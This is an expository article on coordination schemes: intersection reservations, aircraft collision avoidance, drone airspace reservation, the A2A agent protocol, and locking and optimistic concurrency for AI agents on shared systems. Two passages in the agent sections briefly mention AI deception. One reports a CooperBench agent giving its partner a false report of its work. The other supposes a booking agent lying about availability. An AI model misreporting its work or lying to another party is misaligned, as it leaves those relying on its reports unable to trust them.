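Reservations can save a lot of time in light traffic. At a traffic light that alternates between 30 seconds of green and 30 seconds of red, a car that arrives at random and meets no queue waits 7.5 seconds on average. With reservations, if two cars need the same tiles at the same time for two seconds each, one can arrive two seconds later, which makes the average delay one second. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, delays were also much shorter with reservations than with traffic lights when computers drove every car.

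The benefit depends heavily on nearly every car taking part. A human driver without the equipment can't request a reservation or follow a precise path through the tiles, so the manager has to keep a much larger area clear. If 90% of cars have the equipment, all the cars in a group of ten approaching an intersection will have it only 35% of the time. Even at 99%, about one such group in ten includes a car without it. Dresner and Stone added traffic lights for human drivers to their system, but the more time the lights reserve for these drivers, the more the intersection works like an ordinary one.

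ETSI's left-turn example needs much less equipment. A roadside unit detects a car waiting to turn, perhaps from a camera image of its turn signal, and sends an oncoming car a request to slow down. The waiting car turns when its driver or sensors detect a large enough gap. Of the two cars, only the oncoming one needs a radio. If it declines, the other car keeps waiting, as it would have without the request.

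## Automatic avoidance between aircraft and reserved airspace for drones

Two cars that fail to agree on a lane change can both stay in their lanes, but two airliners on a collision course can't both hold their paths. They have less than a minute to choose compatible maneuvers, so large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which tells each crew whether to climb or descend. It is a last resort for when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep the aircraft apart.

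### From interrogation to advisory

In a 2011 booklet, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how TCAS II locates nearby aircraft. It sends coded radio signals called interrogations, usually once a second when traffic is close. Other aircraft reply through their transponders, the same radios that answer air traffic control radar. TCAS works out the distance from the delay before the reply, estimates the direction with its antenna and reads the altitude from the reply.

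The system cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2006, an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil after the business jet's transponder had stopped operating, and all 154 people on the airliner died.

Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), aviation's counterpart to the car beacon. Some TCAS units use these broadcasts to track distant aircraft, but check each position by interrogating the aircraft every minute, or every 10 seconds as it gets closer. Once the aircraft is near in both distance and altitude, TCAS interrogates it every second and no longer relies on the broadcast position. The altitude still comes from the other aircraft's own report, so an error in that report can cause TCAS to fail.

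TCAS decides when to alert the crew mainly by time. If the distance is *r* nautical miles and the aircraft are closing at *v* knots, the approximate time to closest approach in seconds is

*τ* = 3600*r* / *v*.

A similar calculation gives the time until both aircraft are at the same altitude. TCAS issues an alert only if the aircraft are close, or soon will be, both horizontally and vertically. The thresholds grow with altitude:

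| Altitude of own aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 feet |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 feet |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 feet |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 400 feet |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 feet |

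Two airliners at 35,000 feet closing head-on at 900 knots get the first TCAS alert about 12 miles apart and the second at about 8.75 miles, 35 seconds before they would meet. If the second alert depended on time alone, it would come too late for aircraft that drift together slowly, because at a closing speed of 10 knots they would be only a tenth of a mile apart. TCAS therefore also issues the second alert at a fixed distance, which is 1.1 miles at 35,000 feet.

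The first alert, a traffic advisory, is a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare to maneuver. The second, a resolution advisory, tells them what to do.

To choose that advisory, TCAS projects the other aircraft's path and compares it with a climb and a descent by its own aircraft. It assumes the pilots will respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It picks the direction that gives more separation, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the opposite direction gives enough separation. It then selects the gentlest maneuver that achieves the required separation. If the other aircraft moves so that this maneuver is no longer enough, TCAS can call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction.

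### One up, one down

If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units must not select the same direction. The first unit to identify a threat selects a direction and sends the other a message that rules out that direction. If the first aircraft will climb, the second unit may select only advisories to descend or to limit its aircraft's climb. The second unit still selects the strength of its own maneuver. Both units repeat their messages every second until the advisory ends.

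A unit that hasn't received a message chooses its direction from the geometry alone, as it would against an aircraft without TCAS. Occasionally both units identify the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft with the higher Mode S address (each aircraft's fixed 24-bit identifier) then reverses its choice. If both chose to climb, for example, the one with the lower address keeps climbing and the other descends.

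A rule that sends one aircraft up and the other down is easier to accept than a right-of-way rule, because neither crew gives up priority by descending instead of climbing. Each crew only wants to do the opposite of the other, so neither has a reason to misstate its choice.

### How much TCAS reduces the risk

Airliners collide too rarely for anyone to measure the benefit of TCAS directly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate at about one midair collision per 650 million flight hours of jet transport, or roughly one every nine years at today's traffic. The rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, but air traffic control, training and procedures also improved in that time.

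Analysts use radar tracks to build a statistical model of how aircraft meet, then simulate those encounters with and without TCAS. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and respond to their advisories. The FAA booklet gives a similar overall result, with fewer than a tenth as many near collisions as without TCAS. That figure includes a few near collisions that TCAS itself causes.

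The factor of 62 comes from simulations in which both crews comply fully, so it overstates the protection in ordinary service. Radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace in the late 2010s show that crews were correctly following only 55% of initial advisories eight seconds after they appeared. The other responses were too weak, excessive or in the wrong direction, although a weak response may still be enough to prevent a collision.

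### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both planes carried TCAS II. About 50 seconds before they would meet, both crews received a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, the air traffic controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

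After another seven seconds, the TCAS units issued resolution advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller did not know about the advisories and repeated the order for the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

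Either the TCAS advisories or the controller's order could have prevented the collision if the crews had received only one of them. Suppose an aircraft begins its maneuver five seconds after the resolution advisory and climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. It moves about 740 feet by the time the two aircraft meet. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart. If the Tupolev had descended as the controller ordered while the Boeing stayed level, they would have passed about 740 feet apart. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

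The messages between the aircraft had worked, since the two units advised opposite directions. But the controller was not part of that exchange, and it could not stop a crew from following the controller's instructions instead. A similar conflict had occurred over Japan 17 months earlier, when a controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS advised a climb. The crew descended toward a DC-10 that was following its own advisory to descend. Both crews saw the danger and maneuvered in time, but the abrupt movements injured 100 people on the 747.

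After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Under American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

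Engineers also changed the software to cope with a crew that disobeys. The version in use at Überlingen could reverse an advisory, but not when the aircraft were converging within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as happens when both descend together. The first proposed repair would have helped in only half of such cases, according to EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004). The aircraft with the lower Mode S address controlled the choice of direction, so this tie-breaking rule could prevent a reversal that the other aircraft needed.

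Version 7.1, which the standards body RTCA approved in 2008, detects when both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction. It then reverses the advisory for the crew that has been complying and changes the other crew's advisory to match what its aircraft is already doing. In an encounter like Überlingen, the Boeing would be told to climb and the Tupolev to keep descending. Because pilots need time to respond, a reversal can occur only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain before closest approach.

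The same version replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" because some pilots who heard it increased their rate of climb or descent when they were supposed to reduce it. TCAS now announces "Level off, level off", which sometimes requires a larger change than necessary but is less likely to be misunderstood.

### What ACAS X changes

TCAS II relies on many hand-written rules, and engineers have found it hard to predict how changing one will affect the rest. Its successor, ACAS X, instead looks up the best action in a table computed in advance.

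For vertical maneuvers, each entry in the table covers one combination of five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. Katz and colleagues explain how the computer fills in the table, starting at the moment of a possible collision and working backward. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

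*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next situations *s*′ and the maximum over the next actions *a*′. *R* contains a large penalty for a collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. *P* is the probability of reaching each next situation, and it allows for slow pilots and unexpected movements by the other aircraft.

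In flight, ACAS X's measurements are inexact, so it weights the values in the table by the probability of each situation that fits them. It then selects the action with the highest average. Sometimes the best action is to wait. For example, if two aircraft are level at almost the same altitude and still have time, a short delay may show which one will end up higher.

If several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X rates each possible action by its worst value across all of them, then picks the action with the best rating. This gives one answer in situations where the maritime give-way rules might assign a ship contradictory duties, but it can't guarantee that a safe action exists.

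ACAS X uses the same coordination messages as TCAS II, so the two systems can work together while airlines replace their equipment. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* reports that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, improves safety by about 20% over TCAS version 7.1 and gives fewer unnecessary alerts. European simulations of 12 million flight hours found a similar improvement, and resolution advisories fell from 1,624 to 638. The safety improvement was about 47% when one of the pilots ignored the advisory. TCAS was slightly better in some encounters between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. The European Commission (2025) incorporated the amendment into EU rules in February 2025.

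Versions for uncrewed aircraft also advise turns, because many drones can't climb or descend quickly enough. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs. Two aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu, for larger drones, therefore uses a second table to decide which turn to rule out for the other aircraft. If the remote pilot doesn't respond, the drone can carry out the maneuver by itself.

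### Reserving airspace before takeoff

Small delivery drones can avoid many encounters by reserving their routes in advance, which the industry calls strategic deconfliction. ASTM F3548, a standard from the standards body ASTM International, describes how competing companies' planning services can do this without a central controller:

1. An operator gives its service one or more blocks of airspace, each with boundaries, an altitude range, and a start and end time.
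2. The service consults a shared index to find out which other services have flights planned in the same area.
3. It obtains the details of those flights directly from the other services and looks for overlaps in area, altitude and time.
4. If there is no unacceptable overlap, it registers the flight in the index. Otherwise the operator changes the plan.

Suppose one drone has reserved a corridor between 200 and 300 feet from 10:00 to 10:06. A second operator wants to cross it between 250 and 350 feet from 10:04 to 10:08. The blocks overlap by two minutes and 50 feet of altitude, so the second operator can wait until 10:06, fly above 300 feet or go around. The services compare reserved blocks rather than exact paths, so they can find a conflict even when the drones would never be in the same place at the same time.

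Reserving more airspace and time than a drone needs lets the system tolerate small delays and gusts of wind, but leaves space unused. A drone flying at 25 meters per second crosses a 500-meter block in 20 seconds. If its operator reserves the block for five minutes, the drone occupies it for only about 7% of that time.

Two services could also check the same empty space at once and both try to reserve it. A form of optimistic concurrency prevents this. Every registered plan has a version code that changes when the plan does, and a service must submit the current codes for all relevant flights when it registers its own plan. If another plan has appeared or changed since the service checked, the index rejects the request and the service has to check again.

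Higher-priority flights take precedence over earlier reservations. An emergency flight can take space that a delivery drone has reserved, and the delivery operator must then change its plan. If two flights have equal priority and the regulator does not allow overlaps, the earlier reservation normally stands. This second rule gives operators a reason to reserve early and claim more space than they need.

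A drone can stray outside its reserved block of airspace. If it does, its service has to notify services with flights nearby, and those operators must respond while their drones are in the air. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing, a drone delivery company, and Robinson Helicopter disagree about strategic deconfliction and dynamic deconfliction, which deals with conflicts during flight.

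Companies already use shared planning commercially. In July 2024, the FAA authorized Wing and its competitor Zipline to fly in the same airspace around Dallas without observers on the ground, using services that exchange flight plans. This shows that rival operators can coordinate in daily service, but not how many collisions the reservations prevented, since drones flying short routes through a large area might rarely have met anyway.

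### Right of way for aircraft that broadcast

Helicopters and small planes also fly at low altitudes, and most of their pilots do not file plans with drone services. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The rules would make right of way depend partly on whether the other aircraft broadcasts its position.

According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), crewed aircraft that do not broadcast through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative would have to yield to these drones in some circumstances, while those that do broadcast would keep priority. The requirement to yield would not apply to aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C), or over the most densely populated areas.

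Unlike the first buyers of V2V radios, a pilot who installs an ADS-B Out transmitter would benefit immediately under the proposal, by gaining priority over every Part 108 drone. Reliable Robotics, which develops automated aircraft, wants regulators to speed up adoption with incentives such as rebates, according to AIN (2026).

AIN notes, however, that the drones could not use ADS-B Out to broadcast their own positions. A pilot without a transmitter might therefore have to yield to a small drone that is hard to see and doesn't appear on an ADS-B traffic display. If the drone detects other aircraft only through their broadcasts, it can't detect this one either. The maritime rules avoid this problem by assigning the give-way and stand-on roles only when ships can see each other.

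The National Business Aviation Association says its members were particularly concerned about giving drones presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft. It recommended that all airspace users have electronic conspicuity, meaning equipment that makes their presence known to others. Huber (2025), in *Part 108*, counts nearly 3,100 public comments on the whole proposal, and DroneXL (2026) calls right of way the proposal's most contested provision.

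The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all flights below 500 feet, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. This would have made more crewed aircraft detectable, but it would also have forced their owners to install equipment even if they didn't expect to meet drones. The FAA instead proposed to let owners choose between broadcasting and giving up priority.

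In January 2026 the agency responded to the dispute by reopening comments for two weeks. According to the law firm Adams and Reese, the agency asked seven questions about ADS-B Out, electronic conspicuity, and the systems drones use to detect and avoid other aircraft. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office later identified gaps in the agency's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

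The FAA sent its final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, without making the contents public, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The agency has therefore not yet said whether it will keep, narrow or drop the right-of-way provision. The rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline for issuing it.

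## How software agents find each other and delegate tasks

Drone planning services all do the same job, so they need only a shared index and a common format for flight plans. Software agents do many kinds of work, so before one agent can hand a task to another, it must find out what the other offers, where to reach it and how to log in. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol standardizes these steps and the messages that follow.

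### One booking, from card to confirmation

Suppose a company's planning agent needs a room for a dinner, and a venue called Riverside Hall has an agent that takes bookings. In A2A, the agent that wants something done is the client, and the agent that does it is the server. The client starts by fetching the server's Agent Card, usually from a file named agent-card.json at a fixed location on the venue's web domain. This invented card shortens the web address:

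```json
{
  "name": "Riverside Hall Booking Agent",
  "description": "Checks availability and books rooms.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "riverside.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "venueKey": {
      "apiKeySecurityScheme": { "location": "header", "name": "X-API-Key" }
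    }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [ { "schemes": { "venueKey": {} } } ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "book-room",
      "name": "Room booking",
      "description": "Reserves a room for a date and number of guests.",
      "tags": ["rooms", "events"]
    }
  ]
}
```

A card can list several addresses in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. The venue may sign the card, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not require it. The booking then goes through these steps:

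1. The client obtains an API key, a secret code that identifies it to the venue. A2A leaves this step to the two companies, so a person may have to open an account first. The client sends the key with every request, and the server must check it each time.
2. The client sends a message asking for a room for 40 people on March 14.
3. The server could answer a simple question directly. A booking takes longer, so it creates a task, gives it an ID and reports that it is working.
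4. Two rooms are free. The server changes the task's state to "input required" and asks which one the client wants.
5. The client replies in a new message with the same task ID, and the server resumes work.
6. The server marks the task as completed and attaches the confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output.

The task record now looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "task-481",
  "contextId": "spring-dinner",
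  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED",
    "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:31:12.000Z"
  },
  "artifacts": [
    {
      "artifactId": "booking-1",
      "name": "Booking confirmation",
      "parts": [
        {
          "data": { "room": "Garden Room", "date": "2027-03-14", "guests": 40 },
          "mediaType": "application/json"
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

A task can be in one of eight states, apart from a placeholder for "unknown":

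| State | Meaning | Can the task continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The server has acknowledged the task | Yes |
| Working | The server is processing it | Yes |
| Input required | The server needs more information | Yes, after a reply |
| Authorization required | The server needs a credential or an approval | Yes, once it has one |
| Completed | The task finished successfully | No |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | No |
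| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | No |
| Rejected | The server decided not to do the task | No |

A server can use "authorization required" to get a person's approval before doing something destructive. If the client is working for another agent, it can pass the request to that agent.

If the connection drops just after the client sends its first message, the client can't determine whether the server has created a task. The server can use each message's ID to recognize a repeat, but the specification doesn't require this, so a client that resends the message could end up with two bookings. Version 1.0 reduces this risk by letting clients list their tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work under earlier versions.

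### Tools and more decentralized designs

The booking agent still has to look up free rooms in the venue's calendar. It could do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Unlike A2A, which connects agents to each other, MCP connects an agent to tools and data. A program that supports MCP lists the tools it offers, such as "find free rooms" and "add reservation", and the inputs each one needs. The agent then calls the ones it needs.

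The planning agent never sees these calls. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The client receives a card, task states and results, but learns nothing about the server's tools, memory or plans.

Companies can use either MCP or A2A for some jobs. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that the reference agents of IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, mainly use MCP but use A2A for conversational queries.

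Two other designs depend less on services that set the terms of access. In the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), each agent has an identifier and cryptographic keys that its owner controls, so two agents can verify each other's identities without accounts at a common provider. They can then negotiate a message format.

Agora, a research protocol from 2024, lets agents start by communicating in ordinary language. If they often need the same kind of exchange, they agree on a written description of a fixed format, and each agent can then handle those messages with regular code instead of a language model. Two agents could use this to agree on a right-of-way rule for a shared file, but a third agent that uses the file wouldn't know about the rule.

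### What A2A lacks as a signaling standard

A2A only partly helps agents announce themselves. Its Agent Card gives an agent's identity and abilities, much as AIS gives a ship's name and type. But the card stays the same whatever the agent is doing, so A2A has no equivalent of the AIS position report.

In A2A, a task's state changes as work proceeds, but only clients with permission can see it. Servers must not reveal to other clients that the task exists. This protects companies' privacy, but also means that agents working for different clients usually can't learn about each other's work through A2A.

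Suppose two companies share a price file, and each delegates an update to a different A2A agent. The table shows what the agents would need to avoid a conflict:

| Need | What A2A 1.0 offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a change to the price file | Free text or custom data in a message | A standard field for the resource, the change and its timing, and a way to reach agents outside the task |
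| Rank the two claims | An optional time stamp on each task's status | A priority field and a rule for ties |
| Make one agent yield | The server can reject its own task, and its client can ask to cancel it | A request to yield, a duty to comply, and a signal that the file is free again |

None of A2A's eleven operations lets an agent claim or release a shared resource. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference, lists no message or Agent Card field for such a claim. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses A2A to carry negotiations and resolve conflicts, but notes that the specification defines neither process.

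Agents could describe their plans in ordinary text, but under the specification, they should not rely on messages for critical information. A client that loses its connection and reconnects may miss some messages. A request to cancel a task may also fail, because the server only has to attempt the cancellation.

*MPAC* (2026), which proposes a rival coordination protocol, attributes the gap to A2A's structure, in which one agent delegates the work and resolves any ambiguity, so two independent agents have no way to negotiate as equals. The A2A project describes its protocol as enabling "peer-to-peer collaboration", and an agent can be the client in one exchange and the server in another. But within each exchange one agent assigns the work, and the two companies sharing the price file may never have an exchange.

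The gap matters less when one agent controls the resource. Riverside's agent can give the Garden Room to whoever asks first and reject the next request, much as Dresner and Stone's intersection manager rejects a car whose path is already taken. A2A can carry the request and the refusal, but the venue has to choose the rule for deciding who gets the room.

### Extensions and internet drafts

Anyone can add data, rules or operations to A2A by defining an extension. If an Agent Card marks an extension as required, the server must return an error to clients that don't declare support for it. A group of companies could therefore write an extension that requires every task to include a list of the files it will change.

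*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) lists four official example extensions to the A2A protocol (Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol) and finds that none addresses governance. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that the communications company Twilio built to announce how quickly an agent responds, which helps a client choose an agent for a voice call.

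Even a well-designed extension for claiming files would cover only the agents that use it. Another agent could still edit the price file without seeing the claim.

Several internet drafts address parts of the problem. These are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, or to its sister research organization. They expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them.

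*Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes gateways that register agents, check their credentials and find a suitable agent for each request. A separate protocol controls the order in which agents carry out the parts of a task. The draft includes no way for agents to claim shared resources and no rule about yielding. This version expired on August 30, 2026.

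IETF's *Agentic State Transfer* (2026) applies optimistic concurrency to shared data, so a client must indicate which version its change is based on. But the draft does not rank competing changes by importance, so an urgent correction can be rejected because a trivial edit arrived first.

*Inter-Agent Conflict and Resolution* (Janz, 2026) examines agents that manage communication networks and overlap in what they monitor, control and change. The accompanying slides, *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026), divide the conflicts into five types: hard, soft, ordering, impact and intent. The work concerns network management, so it would not give the two companies a ready-made rule for their price file.

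*MPAC* comes closest to supplying all the missing parts, with a protocol for announcing intent, reporting conflicts and resolving them. But it is a research proposal, and other companies' agents may not support it.

### Meanings that nobody can check

More than twenty years ago, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards organization founded in 1996, developed an agent communication language in which every message has a type, such as "inform", "request", "propose", "agree" or "refuse". A receiver can therefore tell whether "Garden Room, March 14" is an offer or a request. A2A, by contrast, labels a message only as coming from the client or the server.

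FIPA defined these types by what the agents believe and intend. Agent *i* may inform agent *j* of a statement φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

The first part means that *i* believes φ. The second means that *i* does not believe that *j* already has an opinion, firm or tentative, on whether φ is true. The intended result is that *j* comes to believe φ.

Suppose Riverside's agent informs a client that the Garden Room is free when it is already taken. The agent complied with the standard if it believed the statement because its calendar was out of date, and broke the standard if it lied, but the client receives the same message in both cases.

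In *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998), the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that nobody can test whether an agent follows a standard based on beliefs without looking inside the agent, and agents from different makers do not give each other that access. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that confirms a room booking for March 14 would be committed to providing the room that day. If another party is using the room then, the agent has broken its commitment, whatever it believed.

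A commitment gives whoever judges a dispute an observable fact to judge. It does not make an agent honest, and someone still has to keep a record and judge disputes.

FIPA's language also had practical problems. It depended on handcrafted vocabularies and was often too rigid for open-ended settings, as Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 newer protocols. Language models can interpret ordinary text, so their developers have less need for handcrafted vocabularies.

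A2A's technical rules avoid Singh's objection. For example, a server must refuse new messages about a finished task and deliver updates in order. A tester can check both rules from outside the server, and the project maintains a kit for integration testing.

The task states are harder to verify. The client can't see inside the server to check that a task marked "working" is being processed. "Completed" means that the task finished successfully, but A2A doesn't define success, so the client has to judge the artifact. That may be easy for a booking, but checking a summary of 500 documents may take almost as much work as writing it. The CooperBench agent that relied on its partner's false report had the same problem.

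A2A does not adopt Singh's alternative either. The "submitted" state only acknowledges a request, and the server may later reject the task if it can't or won't proceed. The protocol does not define what an agent owes a client after accepting a task, so any commitment has to come from the text of the messages or from a contract between the companies.

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* describes IBM's Agent Communication Protocol as having message types for proposals, acceptances, rejections and counteroffers. The protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, but A2A version 1.0 has no such types.

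Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude that newer protocols in general are better at delivering messages than at ensuring that both agents understand them the same way. They argue that current protocols give an agent told to book a flight to Springfield no built-in way to ask which Springfield. This slightly understates what A2A offers, since "input required" exists for such questions, and the specification's example uses it to ask where a traveler is flying from and to. But an agent that wrongly assumes the destination is Springfield, Illinois, has no reason to use it.

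### Who runs A2A, and who uses it

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 followed on March 12, 2026. On August 17, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. As of November 2026, the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

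Companies have not all upgraded at once. Version 1.0 changed the format of cards and messages, and the official JavaScript software kit did not fully support it until July 22, four months after version 1.0 came out. The kits can also handle version 0.3, and a server must treat a request without a version number as a version 0.3 request.

Sources conflict on how widely A2A has been adopted. In April 2026, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organizations and active use in several industries. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) names supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms as areas of use, and lists built-in support from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) confirms that the company updated its agent software for version 1.0 in April. But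 according to a picture caption in Rijo's November article, only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. The caption does not name the firms.

These figures measure different things, since an organization can support a standard without using it. The larger figure comes from groups that promote A2A, and the smaller one is hard to interpret without knowing how Rijo chose the 22 firms. Neither measures how many tasks agents delegate to agents at other companies, though enabling such delegation is the main purpose of a common protocol.

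Competing protocols also keep appearing. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, quotes an analyst who calls the situation a "land grab" and points out that three of the protocols share the initials ACP. Agentic Resource Discovery, a newer protocol written by people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, overlaps with A2A because both help agents find services.

A2A can be useful for delegation even if most agents don't support it, because a client can choose a server that does. But a rule for the shared price file works only if every agent that can edit the file follows it, or if the system that stores the file enforces it.

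## Settling contention over shared files and systems

Two agents can each finish their own task and still leave a shared system broken. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured an example on a live cluster, a group of computers that runs many services. A faulty update had left three services running the wrong image, the packaged program that a service runs. A repair agent had to find and fix every affected service. Meanwhile, a release agent had to create a "canary", a copy of one service that would later receive a small share of live traffic. Their steps interleaved:

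1. The repair agent listed the services and found three with the wrong image.
2. The release agent read the image of the service it was about to copy, which was one of those three.
3. The release agent created the canary with the faulty image.
4. The repair agent fixed its three services.

Both agents reported success. The repair agent's final check listed the canary, but the agent judged that it wasn't part of the incident. The fault raised no alarm because the canary wasn't receiving traffic yet.

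### When the result matches no order

The canary would have ended up with the correct image whichever agent had gone first. If the repair agent had gone first, the release agent would have copied a repaired service. Otherwise, the repair agent would have found the canary and fixed it along with the others.

A run is serializable if everything the agents read, and the final state, could have resulted from the agents working one at a time in some order. One way to check this is to draw an arrow from one agent to another whenever a conflict over the same data means the first must come before the second. The release agent read the faulty image before the repair agent replaced it, so one arrow runs from release to repair. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, so another runs from repair to release. These arrows form a circle, so no order fits both. A run without such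 a circle is serializable.

The lost line in the configuration file fails the same test, because each agent read the file before the other saved it.

Databases have prevented such errors for decades, but language models make them more likely. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an agent may reason for seconds or minutes between reading data and acting on them, while the action itself takes milliseconds. If other agents change a file at random times, once every ten minutes on average, the file has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of changing during a 10-millisecond database operation, and a 39% chance of changing while an agent reasons for five minutes. If the agent relies on ten such files, the chance that at least one changes is over 99%.

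Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that look like poor communication are really conflicts over shared data. They cite an audit that attributed 36.9% of failures in multi-agent systems to misalignment between agents. That category includes more than conflicts over shared data, so it is unclear what share of the failures better control of that data could prevent.

### Locks and circular waiting

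The standard way to use locks is two-phase locking. An agent takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it changes. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock blocks all other agents. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, agents keep their locks until they finish, so no other agent can change what they have relied on.

This guarantees serializability, but the agents may deadlock. In the canary example, the repair agent holds a shared lock on the list of services, so the release agent can't add the canary. The release agent holds a shared lock on the faulty image, so the repair agent can't replace it. The system has to detect the deadlock, cancel one agent's work, undo its changes and start it again.

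*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on a classic deadlock puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. Five models released in 2025 deadlocked in 25% to 90% of episodes when they acted at the same time without exchanging messages. Agents that chose at random deadlocked in 13%.

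Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked most often, in 90% of episodes. With one round of messages before each move, it still deadlocked in 87%. With three rounds, it had no deadlocks in 20 episodes. A fixed rule worked equally well without any messages: even-numbered agents reached for the right fork first, and odd-numbered agents reached for the left. Under this rule, some neighbors compete for the same fork at the start, and the one that misses out holds no fork while it waits, so the agents can't all end up holding one fork and waiting for another.

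Agents can't deadlock over files if they all lock them in alphabetical order. But each agent then has to know from the start which files it will need, and coding agents often find out only as they work.

### Checking before saving

Optimistic concurrency avoids waiting. In its usual form, each agent keeps its changes private until it finishes. If anything it read has changed by then, the system discards the agent's changes and the agent starts again. Otherwise, the system publishes them.

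Restarting wastes little work for a database operation but much more for an agent that has reasoned for several minutes. At the rates above, an agent that relies on one file and takes five minutes per attempt needs an average of 1.65 attempts, or about eight minutes. An agent that relies on ten files needs about 150 attempts, so it would rarely finish while the others kept editing.

Some systems also don't allow private changes. An agent debugging a live cluster, for example, has to test its changes on the cluster itself.

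### Repairing only what changed

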